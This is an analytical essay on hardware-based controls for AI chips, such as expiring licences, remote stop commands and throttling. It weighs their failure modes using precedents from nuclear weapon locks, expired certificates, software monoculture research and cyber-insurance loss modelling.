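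Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, proposed an earlier and simpler design that could add the licence check to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence is for one chip and allows a set number of clock cycles. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip records each used licence's number and rejects any later licence with the same number.

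With this design, an owner can store licences in advance. Petrie treats stockpiles as a loophole, because owners could keep running their chips after the authority had stopped issuing licences. The authority could limit this by issuing more licences only after the chip provides a signed statement that it has used its old ones. But the same stockpile would let an honest owner keep running during an outage, and the chip cannot distinguish an outage from a decision to stop issuing licences.

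Neither design needs a constant connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that chips check licences offline and that owners renew them whenever a connection or a physical delivery is available.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A chip without a licence could also run slowly. Ansari reports that the offline licensing scheme from the American research institute RAND would cut an unlicensed GPU to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Intel already sells processors with some functions locked until the customer buys a licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a chip could restrict just one function, such as memory transfers.

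At 1 per cent of normal speed, 10,000 diverted chips would do the work of 100, which is useless for a large training run. Most honest users would also come close to a complete stop, since a 30-second job would take 50 minutes. An operator could still save work, run diagnostic programs and request a new licence.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose restrictions milder than complete shutdown, partly because they see shutdown as a single point of failure. They simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted one of its caches. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed the chip's processing of a prompt by up to 80 per cent. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed its generation of an answer by a similar amount. At an 80 per cent reduction in speed, a 30-second job would take two and a half minutes. The chip settled at its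 new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a millisecond.

The slowdown still needs a trigger. Ma and Forzani suggest either a detector on the chip, which depends on advances in understanding AI models, or a signed message from a trusted authority. Because every chip relies on the same key, anyone who stole it from that authority could slow them all at once, though this would do less harm than stopping them.

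### Opposite failures

If a chip receives no messages, even by accident, it stops under a licensing system but keeps running under a system of stop commands.

| What goes wrong | Chips that need an expiring licence | Chips that obey a stop command |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the authorisation key | The thief can license any chip, so control ends but the machines keep running | The thief can stop every chip that a message can reach |
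| The authority loses every copy of the key | All chips stop as their allowances run out | All chips keep running, and nobody can stop them |
| Someone captures the authority | The captor can stop all chips by doing nothing, or choose whose chips run | The captor can stop every chip that a message can reach |
| The network fails | Cut-off chips stop when their allowances run out | Cut-off chips keep running, including any that ought to stop |
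| An owner blocks the messages | That owner's chips stop | That owner escapes control |
| A thief signs malicious firmware | The thief can remove the licence check or disable the chips | The thief can make chips ignore the command or disable them |

Malicious firmware defeats both systems if the chip runs its checks in firmware. To install it, a thief would need the chipmaker's signing key or, as Petrie warned in 2024, an employee willing to add a backdoor. The embedded blocks are harder to defeat because they check licences in circuits that firmware cannot change. Malicious firmware could still stop such a chip by failing to deliver licences to the blocks, but it could not make the chip run without them.

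A thief who only copies a licensing key can grant permission but not revoke it, so honest owners might notice nothing. In the worst case, the thief also destroys the authority's own copies. Every chip would then depend on the thief, who could sell licences or let one country's data centres stop by withholding them. The authority would have to recover the key before the chips' existing allowances ran out, because chips with the public key built into their circuits could never accept a replacement.

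Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Each complete backup makes the key harder to destroy but gives thieves another target. Dividing the key among several holders reduces both risks, as long as enough shares survive.

Attackers can also exploit expiring licences without compromising a key, by keeping the authority offline for longer than the licences last. They could flood its servers with traffic, cut its cables or bomb its building.

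### How long a licence should last

Suppose a million chips have licences that expire on evenly spread dates, and each chip renews only when its licence runs out. The licensing authority then goes offline.

| Length of licence | Chips stopped after 1 day | After 3 days | After 7 days | Longest a diverted chip keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 day |
| 1 week | 14% | 43% | 100% | 7 days |
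| 90 days | 1.1% | 3.3% | 7.8% | 90 days |

About 143,000 chips stop each day with one-week licences, and about 11,000 with 90-day licences. The last column applies to a chip that stays switched on or that keeps its permission when unplugged, as in a design with stored licences. On average, a diverted chip has half of its licence left.

The same figures apply if the authority stops the chips on purpose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would halt dangerous training runs, and includes offline licensing among its mechanisms. If the authority began the pause by refusing renewals, a defiant operator with 90-day licences could keep training for almost three months, while one with one-day licences would have to stop by the next day.

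Renewing early removes much of this conflict. Suppose each chip has a one-week licence but replaces it after three and a half days. When the authority goes offline, every chip has at least three and a half days left, so a one-day outage stops none of them. A diverted chip still runs for no more than a week. If the outage lasted a week or more, all the chips would stop during the second half of the first week, about 29 per cent of them each day.

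Evenly spread expiry dates also work better for individual chips than for large training runs, which need thousands of chips at once. In a cluster of 10,000 chips with evenly spread 90-day licences and no early renewal, one chip would stop about every 13 minutes. It would be better to renew all the chips in a cluster together, and different clusters on different dates.

The right licence length depends on how quickly a violator could do serious harm. In April 2025 Aarne and Petrie thought it not particularly plausible that someone who broke the rules on a large scale could cause a catastrophe or gain a decisive advantage within hours. If that is still true, one-day licences add little safety but make accidental shutdown much more likely. The hardware may also set a minimum length. Petrie's 2024 design might record used licences in spare fuses, and existing chips may have only tens or hundreds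 of spare fuses. If a chip has 100 and each licence uses one, licences must last at least about 18 days to cover five years.

A long licence does not keep a chip with an embedded off-switch running after a power cut, because the allowance returns to zero when the chip restarts. If the electricity fails briefly while the authority is offline, the chip stops even if its licence had 89 days left. Stored licences would solve this, but nobody can prepare a licence for a random number that the block has not yet generated.

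Petrie describes an alternative block that uses a permanent counter instead of random numbers. An authority could sign licences for the next few counter values in advance, and the owner could keep them in a safe. This would help honest owners recover from a power cut, but it would also bring back the problem of stockpiled licences.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Designers of nuclear weapons face a similar conflict, which American engineers call "always/never". A weapon must always work when the president orders its use, and must never explode otherwise. A lock that prevents unauthorised use can also prevent authorised use.

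The best-known lock is the permissive action link, a device inside a nuclear weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied troops or a rogue officer might have seized one. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong codes. A locked weapon fails closed, so an attack that killed everyone with access to the codes would leave it unusable.

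For decades, the United States Navy did not use these locks on its missile submarines, because a submarine may lose contact with land. Instead, it required several officers to act together. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case a nuclear attack has destroyed the government, and the crew can launch without a code from London. The decision to use a lock thus depended on whether theft or loss of contact was the greater danger.

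People may also bypass a lock they expect to get in the way. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros so that nothing could delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. Data-centre operators would have a similar incentive to keep a secret way around the licence check.

A nuclear weapon normally sits unused, so a lock that wrongly stays shut does no harm on most days, whereas an AI chip works all day and a false stop immediately affects the people who rely on it. The weapon's lock, called a permissive action link, also has no expiry date. The weapons precedent therefore supports strong locks against theft, but gives much less support to a lock that closes whenever a distant office stops responding.

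### Certificates that nobody renewed

Organisations already run many systems that stop when a date passes. On 6 December 2018 a certificate expired in the Ericsson software that connected phones to several operators' data networks. O2, a British operator, lost data service for most of a day, affecting more than 30 million customers, including those of smaller brands on its network. SoftBank in Japan lost service for about four and a half hours. The failures happened at the same time because the operators used versions of the software with the same expired certificate. If each operator's certificate had expired on a different date, the other operators could have learned of the problem from the first failure.

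An expired certificate can also block its own repair. In March 2018, one stopped Oculus Rift virtual-reality headsets from working. The program that normally installed updates depended on the same certificate, so owners had to download a repair by hand. In May 2019, another expired certificate disabled nearly all add-ons for the Firefox browser. Mozilla sent many users a repair within a day through a separate system it used for experiments.

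Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates from 2011 began to expire in June 2026. Most PCs relied on them, but PC firmware ignores the expiry date during start-up, so machines with only the old certificates kept starting. Microsoft had warned that these machines would still get ordinary Windows updates but would miss new protections for the start-up process. Failing open avoided a huge outage, but it also meant that PCs without Microsoft's latest block list could still run the old boot loaders that ESET found.

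A licensing authority would renew permissions every day, so its staff would get more practice than people who replace a certificate once in 15 years. But its own servers and internal certificates would have less frequent deadlines, and if staff missed one, licensing could stop even though the authorisation key was safe.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, raises the best-known objection. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argues that a built-in control would create a single point of failure and be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It points out that hospital CT and MRI scanners and air-traffic radar systems use its GPUs. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

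Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the American government introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while keeping a way to decrypt them. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found that users could forge the data investigators needed, because only a 16-bit checksum protected it. This let them keep the encryption and shut the government out. Clipper is good evidence that built-in controls can be badly designed, but its best-known flaw let users escape control rather than letting criminals in.

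Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument because foreign buyers may prefer a supplier whose chips no government can switch off. But licensing could also help its sales. Petrie suggested in 2024 that governments might allow exports of otherwise prohibited chips if they had a licence check.

Nvidia already uses expiring permission in some of its own products. According to its *vGPU FAQ*, when software that lets several users share a GPU cannot obtain a licence, the GPU runs at full speed for 20 minutes and then slows down. This differs from a government off-switch because customers agree to it when they buy the software, they can run the licence server themselves, and in many types of installation Nvidia enforces the licence only by contract. Still, the example shows that Nvidia accepts automatic slowdown when it serves a business purpose.

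Nvidia objects most strongly to secret backdoors, which a published licensing system does not need. Its warning about a single point of failure also applies to licensing, and supporters of off-switches have offered several replies.

Quorums and backups protect the key against theft and loss, and long licences allow time to repair an outage. Letting chips run at reduced speed makes a false stop less severe. Aarne and Petrie add that several major states could each have the power to license a chip, so it would stop only if all of them refused. This protects well against outages and against one state capturing the system, but a thief would need only one state's key to license every chip.

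These replies do not settle who should hold the power to disable chips remotely. Ansari thinks the main objection is political, because many states will not accept a system that gives others such leverage over them. Researchers have suggested dividing the power among several countries but have not worked out the details, including what happens when a signatory does not respond.

Exemptions are the most direct reply to Nvidia's examples, and proposals such as CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* already limit operating licences mainly to data-centre chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the Chip Security Act that went further than the June 2026 amendment and prohibited features that could disable a chip "without due process".

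However, a chip's type does not show who depends on it. A hospital's scanner might be exempt while the AI model that analyses its images runs on a governed chip in a distant data centre.

### Which machines should stop

AI accelerators used for training are the best candidates for failing closed. Developers regularly save the state of a training run, so if the chips stop suddenly, they usually lose only the work since the last save and the time the chips stand idle. Licences lasting a few weeks, with early renewal, would keep accidental stops rare while preventing a defiant operator from continuing indefinitely.

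Accelerators that run finished models for the public need a different rule, because hospitals, banks and emergency services may use those models. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips should always let small clusters run anything and large ones run models that authorities had already approved as safe. An expired licence would then stop new development but not existing services. They consider this very hard to build into the first chips, so the realistic choices for those are longer licences or reduced speed.

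Phones should keep running. One phone contributes almost nothing to a large training run, but its owner may need it to call an ambulance, pay for food or log in to work. Even phones without a service contract can still reach emergency numbers in the United States and many other countries.

Hospital equipment should also keep running, because a patient may be harmed before anyone can renew a licence. Slowing the chips would not be a safe compromise, since a scan that should take seconds could take most of an hour. Many hospital record systems already use a better compromise called "breaking the glass", which lets a doctor open a restricted file in an emergency and records the access for later review. A chip in a scanner could likewise keep running when its licence expired and alert the authority, which would send an inspector. Someone might abuse this, but the few chips in a hospital would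 not make a useful training cluster.

Power grids need equipment that stops in some failures and keeps running in others. A protective relay should disconnect a damaged line immediately because it has measured a fault on that line, whereas a missing licence does not indicate a fault. Operators have to match supply and demand from second to second, so thousands of inverters stopping together could cause a blackout even if each one stopped safely. Grid equipment that loses contact should hold its last safe settings, much as Enercon's wind turbines kept generating after the attack on Viasat.

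### Restarting without permission

Deciding case by case is not enough if the machines depend on one another. Suppose a blackout hits a region where data centres use embedded off-switches. When the electricity returns, every governed chip has an allowance of zero and needs a licence. The authority can send licences only if its servers and the phone network work. If the network operator relies on governed chips to manage its traffic, the network and the chips depend on each other to restart. The engineers repairing the system might also rely on AI models that run on the stopped chips.

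Petrie's emergency plan is to send the random numbers and licences by satellite or carry them on storage devices. Each chip produces about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, so a courier could carry the requests from 10,000 chips, about 100 megabytes, on a single memory stick. But the chips would have to stay switched on until the courier returned, because they would generate new numbers after a restart. The authority would also need a way to recognise honest requests if its registry of chips was offline.

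Electricity companies prepare for a similar problem by keeping some power stations that can start without the grid. These stations start from their own batteries or diesel generators, then supply the power that restarts the others. A licensing system would need machines that can start without a licence, including the authority's own servers and the network and grid equipment those servers depend on. These machines should be few enough for inspectors to count, or an owner could hide a training cluster among them.

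The authority may not know about every dependency until something fails. It could look for them early by licensing a few data centres that run no essential services, cutting their power and shutting down its own main servers without warning. If the data centres could not restart from the backup systems, engineers could fix the fault before hospitals or phone networks came to rely on governed chips.

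## Diversity as protection against common failure

Governments could divide the world's devices among several roots of trust, with different makers and keys, so that no single flaw or theft reaches every device. Whether chips stop or keep running after a failure would then matter less, because the failure would affect only some of them. A worldwide stoppage would be much less likely, but only if the roots fail independently, and experiments since the 1980s have found that separately written programs tend to share mistakes. Having several roots also lets anyone who wants to evade the rules look for the weakest one.

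### The monoculture argument

A software monoculture is a large group of computers that run nearly identical programs. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of genetically identical plants. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) pointed out in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* that an attack that works on one of a group of identical computers will work on all the others, though they acknowledged that identical computers are cheaper, more predictable and easier to maintain.

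Forrest and colleagues proposed that compilers, the tools that turn source code into programs, should randomly vary any detail that a program does not depend on. They tested this against the buffer overflow, a common attack. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for input and stores the address of the instruction to return to nearby. If the program does not check the input's length, an attacker can send too much and overwrite that address. To do this, the attacker needs to know exactly how far away the address is. The researchers made a compiler add between 8 and 64 bytes of random padding to larger blocks of memory. This stopped a known attack on a Linux printing program, and two other programs showed no noticeable slowdown.

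*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) used this argument against Microsoft. Geer and his colleagues cited an estimate that Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They argued that worms such as Slammer spread quickly because nearly every computer had the same weaknesses. They also distinguished redundancy from diversification. Redundancy, such as a spare generator, helps when equipment breaks down by chance, but a spare computer with the same flaw as the first doesn't help against an attack that can reach both. The report's publisher, a trade association, had warned against Microsoft's dominance during the American antitrust case, though it said Geer and his colleagues had reached their conclusions independently.

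Random variation would give a shared root of trust only limited protection. It can make flaws in the later firmware harder to exploit, but the mask ROM is the same in every chip of a given design. A chip with a scrambled memory layout also still accepts firmware signed with a stolen key. If each chip ran differently compiled firmware, each would report a different hash, and a regulator overseeing a million chips would need a million approved values. A chip can avoid this problem by rearranging its memory after hashing the firmware.

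### The case for one well-kept system

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, thought the usual warning about monocultures was too simple. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), they recommend combining a monoculture with automatic random variation. They developed the argument at a 2007 workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers.

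*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), the workshop's report, considers three kinds of attack. Configuration attacks exploit a badly configured machine, and a monoculture helps against them because experts can prepare one secure setup for everybody. Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, so Birman and Schneider add random variation. Trust attacks start from one captured machine and exploit its neighbours' trust in it. Diversity makes these easier because a mixed network gives an intruder more kinds of machine to try.

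The case for uniformity is strongest if configuration attacks are the most common kind, but Schneider acknowledges that the participants had no data on whether they are. Random variation tends to turn a successful attack into a crash, which is a poor result for a machine that has to stay available.

Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the 2003 report, had doubts of his own by 2010. In *Software Monoculture*, he points out that computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls, settings and antivirus programs. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also argues that one system locked down by experts is far safer than two run by less skilled staff, and that "two is little better than one" when natural populations contain hundreds of varieties. Differences in firewalls and settings do less to protect roots of trust, because a chip's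 boot ROM is the same whatever network it is on. Expertise matters more for them, since a maker that runs a signing service badly can lose its keys, as MSI did.

Diversity is also hard to achieve. Bradner (2004) calculated that an organisation with operating systems from ten unrelated vendors would have about 10 per cent of its machines at risk from any one flaw, but doubted that it could find more than three such vendors. Three years after the Geer report, businesses still expected diversification to cost more than it was worth, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*. Buyers of AI chips have a similar problem, because Nvidia makes most of those chips.

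In a 2007 column in Communications of the ACM, the software engineer David Parnas used the example of two pumps to set out four conditions for diversity to help. Each pump must be able to do the job alone, the failure of one must not make the other more likely to fail, their designs must differ enough to avoid common faults, and the pumps must work well together. He doubted that computer systems of the time met these conditions.

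When one root of trust fails, machines that use another need to be able to take over. If all French hospitals used one root and all German hospitals another, a failure of the French root would affect every hospital in France, and the German machines could not help patients there. Each hospital would need some machines with each root, and either group would have to be able to do the essential work alone.

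### Dividing devices among several roots

Suppose governments divide devices equally among k roots, and each root has a probability p of failing in a given year, independently of the others. On average kp roots fail, and each failure disables 1/k of the devices, so the expected share lost is

kp × 1/k = p.

Adding roots changes how the losses are distributed without reducing this average, as with separate authorisation keys for batches of chips. The chance that at least one root fails is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that all of them fail is pᵏ. With five roots and a yearly risk of 2 per cent for each, the chance of at least one failure rises from 2 to 9.6 per cent, while the chance of losing every device falls to about 3 in a billion.

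In this example, a shared cause, such as a flaw in a component that all the makers buy, also has a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of disabling every root at once.

| Number of roots | At least one fails, if independent | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared cause | At least half of devices lost, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 1 in 2,500 | 0.54% | 4.4% |
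| 3 | 5.9% | 1 in 125,000 | 0.50% | 0.62% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 3 in a billion | 0.50% | 0.51% |

With five roots, the shared cause makes a total loss about 1.5 million times more likely than if the roots failed independently. Adding a sixth root would barely reduce the chance of a worldwide failure, whereas removing half of the shared risk would halve it. Compared with a single root, three roots reduce both the risk of losing everything and the risk of losing at least half. Two roots greatly reduce the first risk but increase the second, which supports Schneier's view of small numbers.

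The same formula helps to settle the argument about cost. Suppose that dividing a fixed security budget among five makers raises each root's yearly risk from 2 to 5 per cent. The expected share of devices lost also rises to 5 per cent, so a single root is better on average. But if the five roots fail independently, the chance of losing every device falls from 2 per cent to about 1 in 3 million. Diversity is worth the higher average loss if a total failure would be much more than five times as bad as losing a fifth of the devices, which is plausible because the surviving machines are needed for the repair.

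Nobody could confirm a figure like 3 in a billion by observation, since at that rate all five roots would fail together only about once in 300 million years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli raise a similar objection about aircraft software and other software whose failure can kill. They argue that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

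### Programs that failed together

Engineers have tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once and using the majority result. This method, called N-version programming, dates from the 1970s. It works best when the versions fail on different inputs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program, from the same specification, that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million inputs.

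If two programs each fail on 1,000 of a million inputs, and their failures are independent, both should fail on the same input about once. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that, with independent failures, two or more of the 27 programs should have failed together on about 127 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, although most of the programs were very reliable.

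In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Using a different language or tool often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

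Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification requires a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Ron and colleagues note that the students' shared mistakes in the 1980s also came mainly from geometry.

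Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, across all 17,296 possible groups. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of all failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that program. Voting could not remove the circle mistake when two of the three programs had made it.

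These results show that programs from different AI companies can share mistakes, but not that AI makes programs more alike than people do. The students' programs failed together about ten times as often as expected. The AI programs did so 3.7 times as often as expected overall, but 155 times as often among those in Pascal, the language the students had used. The overall ratio is low largely because the one poor program failed so often that many of its failures would coincide with others by chance. AI does weaken the cost argument against diversity, since agents can write extra versions cheaply, though makers would still have to test and maintain them. If the makers of five roots all used the same few models to write their boot code, those models would be a new possible source of common errors.

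### Flaws shared between products

Commercial products may differ more than programs written for an experiment, because their makers start from different designs. In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (2013), Garcia, Bessani and colleagues examined public records of security flaws in 11 operating systems from 1994 to 2011 and found that most pairs had few flaws in common. They wanted to protect groups of computers that keep working correctly while an attacker controls a minority of them. In a group of four that can tolerate one captured machine, an attacker with a single unknown flaw can take over all four if they run the same operating system, but needs a second flaw to capture more than one if their systems share no flaws.

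The study supports choosing products carefully, though Garcia and colleagues warn that the database cannot support definitive conclusions. They assumed that one attack would work on every system with the same listed flaw, which may overstate the danger. On the other hand, the records include only reported flaws.

Different brands can also contain the same component. Gorbenko, Romanovsky and colleagues (2019), in *From Analysing Operating System Vulnerabilities to Designing Multiversion Intrusion-Tolerant Architectures*, studied more than 2,500 flaws in six server operating systems. In the three Linux systems, from Ubuntu, Red Hat and Novell, kernel flaws made up about 40 per cent of the total on average. The three used different versions of the kernel, so they did not share all of these flaws. But Gorbenko and colleagues also found that most flaws newly discovered in old versions of operating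 systems were present in the latest versions too, so mixing old and new releases of one product provides little diversity.

Separate companies can make the same mistakes even when their products share no components. In 2007 Matt Bishop and David Wagner led California's review of voting machines from three makers. In Communications of the ACM's *Inside Risks Columns, 2007* (2007), they called the security flaws "surprisingly similar". All three makers had ignored basic security principles, and federal testing had repeatedly missed the flaws.

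### The evader's choice

Using several roots of trust makes it more likely that some machines will keep working after a failure, but also more likely that some will escape control. If each of five roots has a 2 per cent yearly chance of a break that frees its chips from the rules, the chance that at least one breaks in any year is 9.6 per cent. Over ten years it is about 64 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a single root. A break would free only a fifth of the chips, but out of a million chips that is 200,000, enough for 20 clusters of 10,000.

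Regulators who assigned makes of chip to customers at random would also have to control resale, because evaders could buy second-hand chips of any make whose root researchers or criminals had broken. Attestation has the same weakness as website certificates, where any authority can vouch for any site. If a developer sends a model's weights to any chip with a valid report from one of five makers, a thief needs to forge reports from only one maker.

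Diversity makes it easier to act against a broken root. If only a fifth of the chips used that root, the regulator could stop those chips and let the rest take over essential work. Estonia could similarly suspend its faulty ID cards because older cards and Mobile-ID still worked.

### Several checks inside one device

A maker can instead put several different checks into every device and require all of them to approve. An evader then has to defeat every check and gains nothing by looking for a device with weaker ones. In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues apply a similar idea to software. Their system gives the same input to several automatically varied copies of a program and compares their behavior. If two copies use entirely different memory addresses, an attack that depends on a particular address can work on only one of them, so the other behaves differently and reveals the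 attack. Unlike random padding, this method does not depend on keeping the memory layout secret.

However, requiring every check to approve makes false stops more likely. In the next table, each root or check has a 2 per cent yearly chance of a flaw that lets evaders past it and a 2 per cent chance of a fault that makes it refuse honest owners. All these failures are independent.

| Arrangement | Evaders can free some chips | Honest owners lose every chip |
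|---|---|---|
| One root for all devices | 2% | 2% |
| Five roots, one in each device | 9.6% | 3 in a billion |
| Five checks in every device, all must approve | 3 in a billion | 9.6% |
| Five checks in every device, any three must approve | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 13,000 |

Requiring three approvals out of five protects against both dangers, but a 0.5 per cent shared cause of either would again outweigh the corresponding figure. The circuit that counts the approvals would also be a new target, because an attacker who controlled it could ignore the checks.

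Petrie's off-switch for AI chips needs no central counter, because each of its thousands of blocks controls its own part of the chip. But copies of the same block provide redundancy, not diversity, since one mistake in the design of the licence check could open all of them. Petrie suggests using different algorithms in different blocks and making several physical layouts of the main design. Each design would have to guard operations that the chip cannot do without, or an evader could defeat the weakest design and use only the parts of the chip that design controls.

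### What has to differ

Roots with different brand names are independent only if the things behind them are also separate.

| What must differ | How sharing it could defeat several roots at once |
|---|---|
| Design | Makers adopt the same risky technique, as they did with the optimisation behind Spectre |
| Cryptographic library | One library generates weak keys for every maker that uses it, as in the ROCA case |
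| Key holder | One intruder, dishonest employee or government order reaches several makers' keys |
| Factory | One plant copies secrets from several makers' chips, or adds the same hidden circuit to them |
| Update service | One bad file reaches devices of every make, as CrowdStrike's did |

If five makers share all of these dependencies, and each dependency has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a failure that affects every root, the combined risk is the 0.5 per cent in the earlier calculation. If the makers stopped sharing four of them, the risk of a worldwide failure would fall to 0.1 per cent. That is a large improvement, but still about 300,000 times the figure for independent roots.

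Some of this separation would be expensive. Nvidia and AMD design competing AI chips, but both have relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. A regulator could more easily require separate libraries, key vaults and update servers than a second factory for advanced chips.

Regulation can create a shared cause of failure. Schneider calls technical standards a form of monoculture. If five makers followed one government's specification for operating licences, they would all copy any mistake in it. The authority would also need a separate authorisation key for each make of chip, with different staff and equipment guarding each key, or one theft could defeat all five roots.

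## Estimating the cost of a failure everywhere at once

Dividing devices among several roots of trust does not reduce the average share lost each year. Whether the division is worth the expense depends on how much worse it is to lose every device at once than to lose the same number over several years. Insurers face the same problem when one event hits many of their customers.

The usual estimate for NotPetya's damage is $10 billion, and the two main estimates for the CrowdStrike outage are $1.7 billion and $5.4 billion. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, has modelled an attack on a payment system that costs the world $3.5 trillion. Most devices keep working in all of these events. Scaling the estimates up to a failure of every device is unreliable because people need working devices to repair the broken ones.

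### Why insurers need unrelated losses

An insurer can pay for a house fire because few of its customers have fires in the same year. The usual way to estimate its costs is a frequency and severity model:

total loss in a year = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

N is the number of claims (the frequency), and each X is the cost of one claim (the severity). In the simplest version, the cost of a claim doesn't depend on the number of claims, so the average total cost is the average number of claims times the average cost per claim.

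The insurer also has to survive years with a tail loss, which is a rare, very large loss. Insurers often measure it as the 1-in-200-year loss, the amount that a year's total losses have at most a 0.5 per cent chance of exceeding. They need capital to cover the gap between that amount and the average annual loss.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms, each firm has an average of one outage per century, and each outage costs the firm $1 million. The three cases below differ only in what causes the outages.

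| Cause of the outages | Average yearly loss | 1-in-200-year loss | Capital needed above the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own independent faults | $1 million | $4 million | $3 million |
| Half from firms' own faults, half from a supplier that fails once a century and takes down 50 firms | $1 million | $50 million | $49 million |
| A supplier that fails once a century and takes down all 100 firms | $1 million | $100 million | $99 million |

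If investors want a 10 per cent yearly return on this capital, each firm's premium rises by $3,000 in the first case and $99,000 in the last, even though the average loss per firm is $10,000 in both.

Adding customers reduces the capital needed per firm only if their outages are independent. With 10,000 firms, it then falls from $30,000 to about $2,700. If the firms all depend on the one supplier, it stays at $990,000.

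### Correlation within a firm and between firms

*Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) distinguishes internal correlation, in which one firm's machines fail together, from global correlation, in which many firms fail together. A dishonest employee may damage much of one company's network but rarely harms other companies, so insider attacks have high internal and low global correlation. Worms can have high correlation of both kinds. The paper also estimates the size of the correlations from records of attacks on decoy computers.

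*On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (2006) explains that internal correlation, between failures within a firm, affects whether the firm seeks insurance, while global correlation, between failures at different firms, affects the premium. A shared root of trust would make both correlations high, so firms would have good reason to want cover and insurers would have to charge a great deal for it.

*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) separates common weaknesses, which it calls systematic risks, from contagion, which it calls systemic risk. ROCA was a common weakness, while NotPetya was contagion that spread from one firm to the next. The failure of a shared root could involve both, first stopping the devices that rely on it and then stopping the businesses that rely on those devices.

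Ordinary claims records may not reveal this danger. In the last row of the table, the insurer would have no claims in 99 years out of 100. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) warns that a portfolio can look diversified in normal conditions and still be highly vulnerable to the failure of a shared technology.

### What NotPetya and CrowdStrike cost

The $10 billion estimate of NotPetya's damage came from the White House and spread through the press. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, considers it the most credible estimate but cites no calculation behind it. RAND researchers estimated $3 billion to $57 billion, a range he rejects as too wide. The estimates he keeps run from $8 billion to $10 billion, but the $8 billion comes from an off-the-cuff remark he made himself at an insurance workshop. The agreement between those two figures is therefore weak evidence for either.

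Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the direct losses from the CrowdStrike outage at the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix, which sells cloud monitoring and insurance, put the average loss at $44 million per company, ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. The total and the average imply that about 120 companies lost money. The $5.4 billion covers lost revenue and extra expenses, and health care accounts for $1.94 billion of it, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

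Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the loss, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because many companies had large deductibles and low policy limits. Fortune (2024) reported similar forecasts of the insured loss from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter ($300 million to $1 billion) and the analytics firm CyberCube ($400 million to $1.5 billion).

The total loss is more disputed. Another analytics firm, Cyence, estimated $1 billion to $3 billion, with $1.7 billion as its best guess. Johansmeyer prefers Cyence's figure because the total loss was not much larger than the insured loss in other recent incidents. But Parametrix had a plausible explanation for why insurance would cover such a small share of the loss, and its estimate includes only some of the affected companies.

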